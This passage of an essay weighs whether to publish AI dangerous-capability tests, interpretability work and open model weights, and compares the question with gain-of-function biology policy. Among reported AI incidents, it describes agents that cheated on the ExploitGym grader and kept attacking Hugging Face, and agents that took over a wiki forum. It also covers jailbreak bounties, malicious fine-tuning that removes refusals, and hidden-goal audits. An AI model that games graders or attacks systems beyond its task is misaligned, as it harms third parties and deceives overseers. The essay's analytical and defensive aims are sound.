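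Testers can avoid much of this risk by not making the material. The uplift trials described earlier used harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks. Graders can also delete each answer after scoring it, although that makes the grading harder to check later.

### Four ways to disclose a result

An evaluator who has finished a test can publish everything, publish with parts removed, publish after a delay, or share the results privately.

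*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) is a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The researchers released nearly all of their material, withholding only the most sensitive. Anyone can use the questions to check a developer's claims or to test ways of removing dangerous knowledge from a model, but someone trying to restore that knowledge can also use them to measure progress.

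Götting, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) were more cautious with their *Virology Capabilities Test*, which has 322 questions about solving practical problems in virus laboratories. They published the scores but not the full set of questions. The main result was that OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. The public has to trust the researchers about the quality of the questions, but attackers learn little except that the model is worth trying.

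Redaction falls between these two. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and then published their findings on the Hugging Face incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Such a statement is useful because readers can't otherwise tell whether a company removed a detail because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

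Delayed disclosure is common for software flaws. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for them, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The deadline stops the maker from keeping the flaw quiet forever.

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find weaknesses, can leave out that deadline. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single method of getting past its ChatGPT agent's safeguards on ten biology questions. Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement keeps effective attacks away from criminals, but it also lets the company decide whether the public ever hears about them.

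We can compare these options by extending the earlier example of the evaluator's cyberattack tasks, in which all the figures are invented. Publishing the tasks helped attackers, which raised yearly risk by 0.1 percentage points, but it also helped defenders, which lowered yearly risk by 0.3 points.

| Option | Attackers' gains | Defenders' gains | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the tasks secret | 0 | 0 | 0 |
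| Publish everything | +0.10 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| Publish without the most dangerous tasks | +0.03 | −0.25 | −0.22 |
| Share privately with developers | +0.01 | −0.24 | −0.23 |
| Share privately for six months, then publish; developers fix the weakness | +0.015 | −0.27 | −0.255 |
| Share privately for six months, then publish; nobody can fix it | +0.055 | −0.27 | −0.215 |

Every option is better than secrecy, so an evaluator who compares full publication only with secrecy will approve publication and miss four better choices. A six-month delay is the best option if developers can use the time to fix the weakness. If they can't, delay is worse than keeping the tasks private, because attackers still get the full benefit when the six months end.

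The ranking depends on how many defenders the evaluator can reach privately. In the table, private sharing provides 80% of the defensive benefit of full publication. If it provided only 60%, private sharing would reduce the risk by 0.17 points, and full publication would be better. This could easily happen with open-weight models, which thousands of organisations run without contact with the developer.

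Wider testing can also find problems that a small group misses. Before Anthropic introduced one set of classifiers, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to find a single method that would defeat a prototype across a range of dangerous questions, and none succeeded. When the company opened a later version to the public in February 2025, someone found one within days. The two versions differed, so the comparison is imperfect, but the result suggests that private testing by a chosen group can give too much confidence.

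For knowledge that nobody can patch, such as practical virology, the best default seems to be sharing the test privately and publishing the scores. For a weakness in a model that runs on its developer's servers, it usually makes more sense to delay publication until a fixed deadline. The case for full release is strongest when outsiders need to repeat the test and it contains little that attackers could use. How soon others would find the same thing also matters, as it does with software flaws.

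### The cost of not testing

An evaluator who never runs a dangerous test adds no risk of their own, so they would do perfectly under a ceiling on each actor's contribution, even if a developer then released a dangerous model that nobody had examined. The baseline for an evaluation has to include what would happen if the model were not tested.

Incidents can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's first incidents dated from April 2026, but the company began the review that found them only in late July, after OpenAI's disclosure. According to *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026), OpenAI disclosed another incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki forum, only after Reuters reported it. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such cases systematically and investigate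 the most serious ones in depth.

Testing can also stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI halted the roll-out of a new model after it fell short in tests of whether it stayed within its instructions and accurately reported what it had done. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, the complexity scientist Andrea Baronchelli compared releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail, which implies an absolute test.

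Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight of how companies make such choices. Barez also warned that a test can't reveal everything a model might do in a new situation. Baronchelli added that testing agents one at a time may not predict how they behave in groups. In the July incident, agents with separate tasks ended up working together, which supports Baronchelli's point.

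These limits are a reason to combine tests with other safeguards, but they don't justify skipping the tests, because an untested model has the same flaws without anyone knowing about them. A sensible rule would hold developers responsible for the risk of releasing an untested model and hold testers to a strict standard of containment. Neither group could then make its own risk look lower by leaving the model untested.

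### Do published scores speed up development?

Some people worry that capability evaluations help developers build more powerful models. A public score gives engineers a clear goal, lets a company advertise its lead and shows investors where progress is fast. A safety group that writes the first good test of an important skill may make the danger it hoped to measure arrive sooner.

Developers would plausibly improve skills such as coding or mathematics anyway, because companies have many tests of their own and customers who will pay for better results. This is less plausible for an unusual skill, such as getting around a monitor, which few developers would otherwise have measured in detail.

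There is good evidence that developers pursue high scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on a popular public ranking before releasing Llama 4. Developers also help pay for tests. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them.

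But chasing a score doesn't always make a model more capable. A company that tries 27 versions and publishes the best result will get a higher score partly through luck. In an extreme case, most of the ExploitGym agents had already got the answer by cheating but kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read that the grader also checked the method. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't, so the extra attacks gained them nothing. Pursuing the score contributed to a real break-in without speeding up useful research.

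Safety scores can have the same problem. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found that scores on many safety tests are closely correlated with general ability, so a developer could improve its safety score just by building a more powerful model. Barez makes the related point that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared may leave the cause of the problem in place.

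In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defended publishing such information. He accepted that it might attract more investment to AI, but argued that a better understanding of what models can do would reduce the overall risk. Governments can hardly prepare for an ability they don't know about, and a sudden public discovery could be more dangerous than a gradual one.

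No study appears to have measured how much a particular safety evaluation sped up AI progress. Measuring this would require knowing what developers would have worked on without the evaluation. One more coding test probably has little effect, since so many exist already. An evaluator who devises the first test of a dangerous skill has more reason for caution, and could keep the questions private and publish only whether each model has crossed a stated limit. This would still warn governments and the public without giving developers a ranking to compete on.

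## What do the two tests say about releasing interpretability research, tools and model weights?

A researcher who publishes a method, a program or a model's weights can't take it back, even if they were wrong about what would have happened without the release. Most interpretability research and many testing tools probably still pass the marginal test. The test is least reliable for model weights, because developers compare each release with a baseline that keeps rising.

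### Why a mistake costs more

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, released the weights of its Inkling model in July 2026 under a licence that lets anyone redistribute them. Someone with no connection to the company has already posted a copy on Hugging Face, on a page titled *Inkling*. That copy would remain even if the company deleted its own files.

As an invented example, suppose a developer is 90% sure that releasing a model adds no risk because attackers already have something as good. If the developer is wrong, the release adds 0.5 percentage points of risk per year. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can withdraw it after noticing the mistake. If that happens after six months, the expected added risk is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025 points. If the weights are public, the added risk lasts until attackers can get something equally good elsewhere. If that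 takes three years, the expected added risk is 0.1 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.15 points, six times as much.

A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, so waiting leaves it free to publish or withhold them later. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab therefore proposes widening access in stages, and choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage. The Chinese developer Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.AI wrote with the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, selected security partners tested the model first. Z.AI then offered wider access through its own servers, and published the weights last. However, defenders and researchers go without the weights while a developer waits.

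### The 2023 debate about interpretability

Interpretability researchers look for signals inside a model that correspond to particular ideas and trace how these signals combine to produce an output. In 2023, AI safety researchers debated whether to keep publishing this work.

They worried that people who understand models better can also build more powerful ones, and they already had an example. Researchers at Anthropic had described "induction heads", small mechanisms that continue a pattern by finding where it occurred earlier and copying what came next. In late 2022, a team led from Stanford used simple tasks based on this ability to study why a rival type of language model performed poorly, then designed an improved version called H3.

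In April 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, supported interpretability research but urged researchers to keep it private if it began to significantly advance AI capabilities. Later that month, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan argued that no single rule fits all interpretability work. They suggested that researchers publish work widely if it is unlikely to advance capabilities, and otherwise show it first to a few trusted people. Supporters of publication pointed out that it lets outsiders check results and newcomers learn from them. They also hoped that interpretability would eventually reveal deception that tests of a model's behaviour miss.

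Since then, researchers have mostly kept publishing, and both Google DeepMind and Anthropic have released interpretability tools. The feared gains in capability have been hard to find. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models use a design from the same family as H3, but other researchers were already developing that family, and induction heads were only one influence on it. Larger training runs and new ways of training models to reason seem to have improved capabilities much more. But companies don't announce everything they learn from interpretability, so its full effect is unknown.

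The evidence of benefits is mixed too. In an experiment published in March 2025, Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team with only ordinary access failed. The successful teams used interpretability as one of several methods. The same month, Google DeepMind researchers reported that a popular interpretability method was worse than a simpler technique at detecting harmful requests, and said they would give the interpretability method lower priority. People have also used some interpretability findings to weaken the safeguards of open-weight models.

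A rough calculation shows how much a published finding might speed up AI. Suppose that the whole field makes AI training three times as efficient each year, and that a finding adds a further fraction g. The finding then brings progress forward by at most:

time gained = ln(1 + g) / ln(3) years

A finding that improves efficiency by 1% saves about three days, one that improves it by 10% saves about a month, and one that doubles it saves nearly eight months. The gain is smaller if someone else would soon have made the same discovery. Most interpretability papers are probably closer to the 1% case, if they improve efficiency at all. This supports Hobbhahn and Chan's approach of publishing most work while taking more care with the rare finding that could matter a lot.

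### Do safety methods speed up AI?

A similar dispute concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind that people prefer. Safety researchers, including Paul Christiano, helped develop it because it is hard to write down exactly what people want from a model.

RLHF also made models much more useful. In experiments OpenAI published in 2022, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and investment in AI rose sharply. Some critics concluded that safety researchers had sped up the AI race they were worried about.

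Christiano answered them in January 2023, in "Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research". He thought developers could have made similar products with simpler methods, such as training models on examples of good answers. He also thought that avoiding RLHF would at best have slowed progress for a while, followed by faster and more abrupt change once people realised what models could do. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that good examples would have been much harder to produce.

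They disagreed about how soon something like ChatGPT would have appeared without RLHF, which no experiment can settle. If it would have appeared six months later, RLHF brought forward the investment boom by six months, but also any safety benefits that the simpler methods would have provided. If it would have taken three more years, both effects were much larger.

The *Safetywashing* study by Ren, Basart and colleagues, mentioned earlier, offers a partial check on other safety research. It combined dozens of models' scores on ordinary tests into one measure of general ability and compared that with their scores on safety tests. For TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the correlation was about 0.8. It was much weaker for some other tests, including some measures of bias. On tests of dangerous knowledge, more capable models tended to be more dangerous.

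This matters for a marginal test because models' general ability is likely to improve anyway. If a safety score rises whenever models become more capable, research that raises the score by making models more capable adds little safety that wouldn't have come soon anyway, and it may still speed up AI. Research on problems that don't shrink as models improve is more likely to add safety that wouldn't have come otherwise. But a correlation across models doesn't show that any particular method makes models more capable, so researchers would need to test a method's effect on both safety and capability scores.

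### Who gains from open tools?

Some open tools help attackers very little. Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released in 2024, runs tests on AI models and scores the answers. It saves evaluators a lot of work and makes their results easier to compare, but an attacker rarely needs such careful comparisons.

Automated auditing tools are more useful to attackers than interpretability research is. In Petri, a tool Anthropic released in October 2025, one AI model holds many conversations with the model under test, and another scores them for problems such as deception. Someone could use a similar program to search for ways around safeguards. But an attacker needs only one method that works, and may find it by hand, while a defender has to check thousands of situations. Automation therefore probably saves defenders more work than it saves attackers.

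Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), at the nonprofit FAR.AI, released a toolkit that removes an open-weight model's safeguards and measures what the model can then do. They call the difference in dangerous capabilities with and without safeguards the "safety gap". *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* argues that measuring this gap will encourage developers to build stronger safeguards. The researchers hope to repeat the success of AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that helped make image-recognition systems more robust.

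The substitution argument is fairly good here, because people have already published versions of many open models with the safeguards removed. An attacker can download one of these instead of using the toolkit. The argument is weaker if the model is new and nobody has modified it yet, or if the toolkit makes removing safeguards much easier.

Evaluators' test questions can also be used to train models. In 2025, OpenAI deliberately made one of its models more dangerous, to find out what attackers could do with it. The training data included the biology and chemistry questions from WMDP, the open test set described earlier, but OpenAI used many other sources, so it is unclear how much these questions contributed. An evaluator who publishes test questions should count both this use and their use for measuring progress.

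Security tools are the hardest case, because finding a flaw is the first step in both fixing and exploiting it. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a competition for automated systems that find and fix flaws in open-source software. In the August 2025 final, the systems found 86% of the flaws the organisers had planted and fixed 68%. The rules required the finalists to release their systems publicly. A tool that also writes the fix should help defenders more than one that only finds the flaw, but users are still exposed until they install it.

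This delay has become more dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 report on Firefox, whose developers publish fixes in its open-source code before users receive the update. The researchers used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to turn these fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. The victim would need to click only once. The specialists in Ablon and Bogart's study typically took about three weeks to write an exploit.

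Someone who publishes a tool for writing such exploits could now argue that GLM-5.3 can already write them. But Z.AI could have made the same argument for releasing GLM-5.3's weights only if an earlier open-weight model could write them too.

### How OpenAI assessed gpt-oss

OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, after an unusually detailed test of what attackers could do with it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers had usually tested how often the released version of an open model refused harmful requests. But an attacker can retrain the model to stop refusing, so the researchers did this themselves and called it "malicious fine-tuning".

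OpenAI's researchers imagined a skilled attacker who had millions of dollars' worth of computing power but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. First, they rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused. Then they trained one version on biology questions and web browsing, and another on 264 hacking challenges.

The biology tests compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed o3 model that didn't refuse requests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Comparing gpt-oss with o3 therefore indirectly tested its absolute risk, while comparing it with the open models tested its marginal risk.

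| Compared with | Biology | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests and worse on the others; about equal on average in outside tests | No better on any test |
| Open-weight models | Usually the best, and clearly ahead on one test; about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model in outside tests | Not compared |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to biological risk but did not significantly advance what was possible. Their conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

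The researchers didn't retrain the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could get from them and overestimated what gpt-oss added. But they acknowledged that more data and better tools might have made gpt-oss more dangerous. In the cyberattack tests, they compared gpt-oss only with o3, so those results are of little use for judging what it added beyond other open models.

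The baseline was also new. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out in July 2025, less than a month before gpt-oss. The nonprofit SecureBio, which worked with OpenAI on the outside tests, finished its analysis before either was available. A release can therefore look less risky because its developer waited a few weeks while other companies released their own models.

OpenAI emphasised marginal risk more than in earlier releases because it could do so little after releasing the weights. But the same lack of control is a reason to set a stricter absolute limit, since a developer can't add safeguards later if the risk turns out to be too high. Wallace and colleagues recognised part of this problem, warning that developers should consider absolute risk too because a series of small steps could push open models to high or critical levels of danger.

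### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab asked mainly whether Inkling would add "material incremental risk" beyond what existing open-weight models posed. The company accepted that being less dangerous than the most dangerous models was not enough, so it also considered whether Inkling might make harmful abilities easier to use, for example because people can customise it or because it handles images and sound.

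The company tested what Inkling knew about weapons and cyberattacks and whether it could put that knowledge into practice. It also looked for worst-case abilities by fine-tuning the model. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk, and released the weights on July 15, 2026.

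Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) compares Inkling's general abilities with those of five open-weight models, including GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. GLM-5.2, released the month before, did better on all six tests of coding and other long tasks where the card gives scores for both models. This supports the company's conclusion, but the card contains no scores for dangerous abilities, so readers can't check how close the models were on those abilities.

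Such gaps are common. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports with 23 criteria for describing chemical and biological tests. At least one report fully met eight of the criteria, and another eight were met in part. But reports on individual tests usually fell far short of best practice. An outsider would struggle to verify from such reports that a marginal risk is small.

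Earlier open releases also helped to produce Inkling. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), Thinking Machines used data generated by Kimi K2.5, one of the models on the card, and by other open models in the last phase of Inkling's training. When Moonshot AI decided to release Kimi K2.5, a full account of the marginal risk would have included the models that others would build with its help.

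Two weeks after releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines Lab released a smaller model, Inkling-Small, and reached the same conclusion about its risk. The *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) shows that the smaller model did slightly better than Inkling on all four coding tests. The compressed version of Inkling needs at least four Nvidia B300 chips, while Inkling-Small can run on one. Far more people can therefore afford to run Inkling-Small, which a comparison of abilities alone would not show. The company compared Inkling-Small's risk with what was "already available in the open-weight ecosystem", but did not explain on the card whether this included Inkling.

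### How far behind are open models?

Developers of open-weight models often argue that their models trail the best closed ones. The size of this lag depends on what researchers measure. Epoch AI has estimated the lag in general ability several times, and Barry applied a similar method to cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI used its own hacking tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *How far behind are open models?* combined 17 tests of various abilities.

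| Source | What it measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months |

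Open models lag further behind on private tests, perhaps partly because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. A developer could therefore choose a test that makes an open model look closer to the frontier or further from it.

AISI says a lag gives defenders time to prepare, because they can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so by its tests that time has shortened.

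But a steady lag doesn't keep open models safe, because they improve as closed models do. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, describes open models as being in "a state of perpetual catch-up". Epoch AI's index of general ability gives gpt-oss a score of 140.8 and o3, the closed model OpenAI compared it with, 147.3. The open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026, nine months after o3's release, and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April. The margins of error overlap, so the exact order is uncertain, but the trend is upward.

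In February 2026, a developer with an open model as capable as o3 could have argued that releasing it added almost no risk beyond that of Kimi K2.5. In August 2025, the same model would have matched the closed model OpenAI used for comparison and been well above gpt-oss in capability.

Some people argue that American companies should release more open models because Chinese open models are strong. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority or risk ceding the field to China. Releasing safer models could reduce accidents if businesses and ordinary users switched to them. It would do less to stop deliberate misuse, because attackers could still download the Chinese models or remove the safeguards from the American ones. If the American models were also more capable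 than the Chinese ones, attackers would gain from their release.

### Should scrutiny depend on the distance from the frontier?

Concordia AI and Z.AI's framework of November 2026 would apply only light scrutiny, such as a simplified evaluation, to open models that are much less capable than the best closed ones. Z.AI develops open-weight models, so it has an interest in how strict these rules are.

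Suppose the best closed model scores 40 on a test of dangerous ability and gains 2 points a month, and open models trail by six months, or 12 points. If a score of 60 is enough for a serious attack, a closed model reaches it after 10 months and an open model after 16. That open model is still 12 points behind the best closed model, just as the harmless one released 16 months earlier was, so it gets the same light scrutiny. These numbers are invented, but the same thing happens whenever the lag and the rate of progress are steady.

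Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is a real case to test the rule on. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5, according to NIST, the US standards agency. The previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, had reached only step 11, so Kimi K3 was a large improvement for an attacker who wanted a model without enforceable safeguards. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3's built-in safeguards didn't block offensive work at all.

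The gap in ability between open and closed models also leaves out safeguards and cost. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes GLM-5.2 as only a few months behind on ability but far behind on safety. In AISI's tests, on tasks that both models always solved, the closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about 45 times as many attempts with the open model.

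It is also unclear which closed models should count as the frontier. danielms (2026), who works for a company that serves open-weight models, argues in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* that AI companies' unreleased models are far ahead of open ones and pose the more urgent danger. If the frontier included those unreleased models, almost every open release would be well below it, and a company's secret progress would loosen the rules for everyone else's releases.

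The framework also sets "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and would suspend the release of any model that crossed one. It advises developers to set lower capability limits for open models than for closed ones, and to review regularly whether small increases have added up. It treats testing maliciously fine-tuned versions as a necessary step before release. But a simplified evaluation might miss that a model has crossed a red line.

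For misuse, a better baseline would be the most dangerous model that attackers can already run without safeguards. Kimi K3 would then have received the most intensive checks, because it was well ahead of GLM-5.2. This baseline would also rise with each release, so a later model that only matched Kimi K3 would still look harmless. Developers could avoid this by running the full worst-case tests on every open model above a fixed level of dangerous ability, however far ahead the closed models were.

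## How has biology judged safety research that could itself cause an outbreak?

Some scientists make dangerous viruses more dangerous so that the world can prepare for natural outbreaks. Critics reply that an accident or a theft could start the kind of outbreak the work is meant to prevent. An evaluator who builds a dangerous test for an AI model similarly accepts some risk now to learn about a larger one.

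People usually call this work "gain-of-function research", but the term also covers many harmless experiments. The dispute is mostly about microbes that would probably spread easily among people and make them seriously ill.

### The dispute over the H5N1 papers

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed close to 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each changed the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a stand-in for people. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* explains that the teams were looking for genetic warning signs that health officials could watch for in wild viruses.

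The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed the two papers before publication. It recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the work. The board thought the world needed to know that H5N1 could adapt in this way, because until then nobody had been sure.

But Fouchier had already announced the result at a conference, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. Like the laboratory in the earlier example that announces it can switch off a model's refusals, he had revealed that it could be done, so cutting details from the papers could protect only the method.

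In March 2012, the board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some clarifications. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought the revised papers didn't describe a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, and so would not help an attacker in the near term. They had also heard new evidence that the findings could help countries monitor wild viruses, and they feared that censorship would damage international cooperation on flu.

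Another argument was that much of this was already known. The board noted that both teams had used well-known techniques. Kawaoka told Scientific American that the board had come to understand that viruses already in circulation were only a few changes away from the one in his paper. Neither point shows that attackers had a substitute. A known technique does not tell an attacker which changes will work, and a wild virus that still needs a few changes does not yet spread between people. The board treated the familiar techniques as a reason for caution. Other laboratories were likely to try similar experiments, so it wanted a detailed analysis of risks and benefits before anyone did.

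The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper would help attackers immediately and that its benefits would take much longer to arrive. They applied the same standard as the majority but disagreed about what the paper revealed. That standard tested both what the information would add and how large the risk was in absolute terms. The board would support publication unless attackers could directly misuse the information to create a significant, near-term risk, or the risk was so great that "no amount of potential benefits" could justify it.

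One dissenter, Michael Osterholm, complained in a leaked letter that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to get a reversal. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* also reports his warning that Fouchier already had another result, which would surely be the next paper to need review. (Osterholm directs the research centre that publishes CIDRAP.) If a board judged that next paper only by the risk it added, it would treat the current paper as already public.

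Both papers appeared by June 2012. The board had wanted a way to share sensitive details only with people who needed them, as some evaluators now do with AI tests, but no workable system existed.

### One laboratory for one year

In October 2014, the US government paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or more contagious. Two months later, *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) supported the pause and estimated the absolute risk from one laboratory working for one year.

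They started with accident records. US laboratories working with certain dangerous agents at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level, had reported four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory-year. The rest of the calculation is multiplication:

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a worker is infected, per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
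| Chance that the infection spreads worldwide | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of a pandemic, per laboratory-year | 0.01% | 0.12% |
| Share of the world's 7 billion people infected | 24% | 38% |
| Share of infected people who die | 1% | 60% |
| Deaths in a pandemic | 17 million | 1.6 billion |
| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | 1,700 | 1.9 million |

Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated, after rounding, that the chance of a pandemic was between 0.01% and 0.1% and that expected deaths were between 2,000 and 1.4 million. They first estimated that a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, but this range did not match their own inputs, and they later corrected the totals.

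The high estimate is more than 1,100 times the low one. Most of this gap comes from the share of infected people who die, which nobody can know for a virus that doesn't exist yet. The 0.2% is also uncertain because it is based on only four infections. By a standard calculation, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.5%. A second set of records, from laboratories at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), gave about one infection for every 100 full-time workers per year.

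Lipsitch and Inglesby noted that their numbers could be too high, for example because such experiments often take place in laboratories with extra precautions and because a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people. The numbers could also be too low, because the count of infections covered only level 3 laboratories while the count of laboratory-years included other levels, and because other countries may have weaker standards.

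The risk also grows with the amount of research. If ten laboratories worked for ten years, and each carried a 0.01% to 0.1% risk of causing a pandemic per year, the chance of at least one pandemic would be between 1% and 9.5%. An opinion piece in Scientific American used the same range to argue that people had never knowingly accepted such a risk for an experiment. But nobody had set a risk limit for this research like the ones regulators have set for aircraft and nuclear plants.

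These critics measured risk in absolute terms but judged benefits against the alternatives. Lipsitch and Inglesby argued that a dangerous experiment should get credit only for benefits beyond what the same money could achieve elsewhere, such as in safer flu research or better vaccines. They also saw no sign that the H5N1 experiments had changed how governments prepared for H5N1. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, drew a similar rule from the Nuremberg Code on medical experiments, which allows a risk to life only if safer methods can't provide the same benefit. Before building a dangerous test, an AI evaluator could ask whether a safer one would provide the same benefit.

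### Gryphon's comparison

During the pause, NIH paid the consultancy Gryphon Scientific $1.1 million for an independent assessment of risks and benefits. Casagrande (2016) told the advisory board in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* that Gryphon measured the change in risk compared with research on ordinary, or "wild-type", strains.

There was little choice but to compare the risks of different strains, because nobody had collected much of the data that an absolute estimate needs, such as how often laboratory workers make particular mistakes. If workers are equally likely to spill either strain, the unknown rate of spills cancels out of the comparison.

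Gryphon found that the added risk depended heavily on what researchers changed. Making a flu virus or coronavirus spread more easily could add a lot of risk, while some other changes added little. Some work also had benefits that would be hard to get in other ways, such as flu strains that grow fast enough for vaccine production. After seeing the assessment, the NSABB (2016) concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight.

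The comparison helped to rank experiments, but it could not show whether any was safe enough. Suppose a modified strain is ten times as likely to cause a pandemic as an ordinary one. If work on the ordinary strain carries a risk of one in 10 million per laboratory-year, work on the modified strain carries one in a million, which many people might accept. But if the ordinary strain's risk is one in 10,000, the modified strain's is one in 1,000. *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz, 2015) used largely Gryphon's own numbers for a separate analysis of the accident risks, but Klotz had less than a month to study a thousand-page report.

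For its baseline, Gryphon also assumed that laboratories would otherwise work with ordinary strains. This assumption is reasonable if a researcher who can't modify a flu virus will study an unmodified one instead, but it understates the added risk if the researcher would otherwise do something harmless.

Even the choice of ordinary strain was debatable. In February 2016, Casagrande discussed using the 1918 flu virus for comparison. That virus caused one of the deadliest pandemics in history, so most modified strains would look mild beside it. It had also died out, and laboratories had it only because scientists reconstructed it in 2005, so using it would have made one risky experiment the baseline for later ones.

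Better data would make absolute estimates less uncertain. In August, NIH (2026) proposed that the institutions it supports report every confirmed or possible laboratory infection, and any escape that could endanger the public. These reports could improve the first row of the table, but not the row on deaths.

### From a pause to a ban

US rules have changed several times since the H5N1 dispute, and so has the kind of evidence that brings an experiment under them.

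| Rule | What brought research under it | Type of trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 policy | Work with one of 15 listed agents or toxins that could have certain dangerous effects | Fixed list, then a predicted effect |
| 2014 pause | Work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or contagious in mammals | Fixed list, then a comparison with the starting virus |
| 2017 framework | Work expected to produce an enhanced pathogen likely to spread uncontrollably and cause serious illness | Predicted property |
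| 2024 policy | Some work with listed agents, and work expected to produce or enhance a pathogen with pandemic potential | Fixed list for one category, predicted property for the other |
| 2025 order and 2026 policy | Work that could have one of seven effects and seriously harm society | Predicted effect, partly a comparison with the starting agent |

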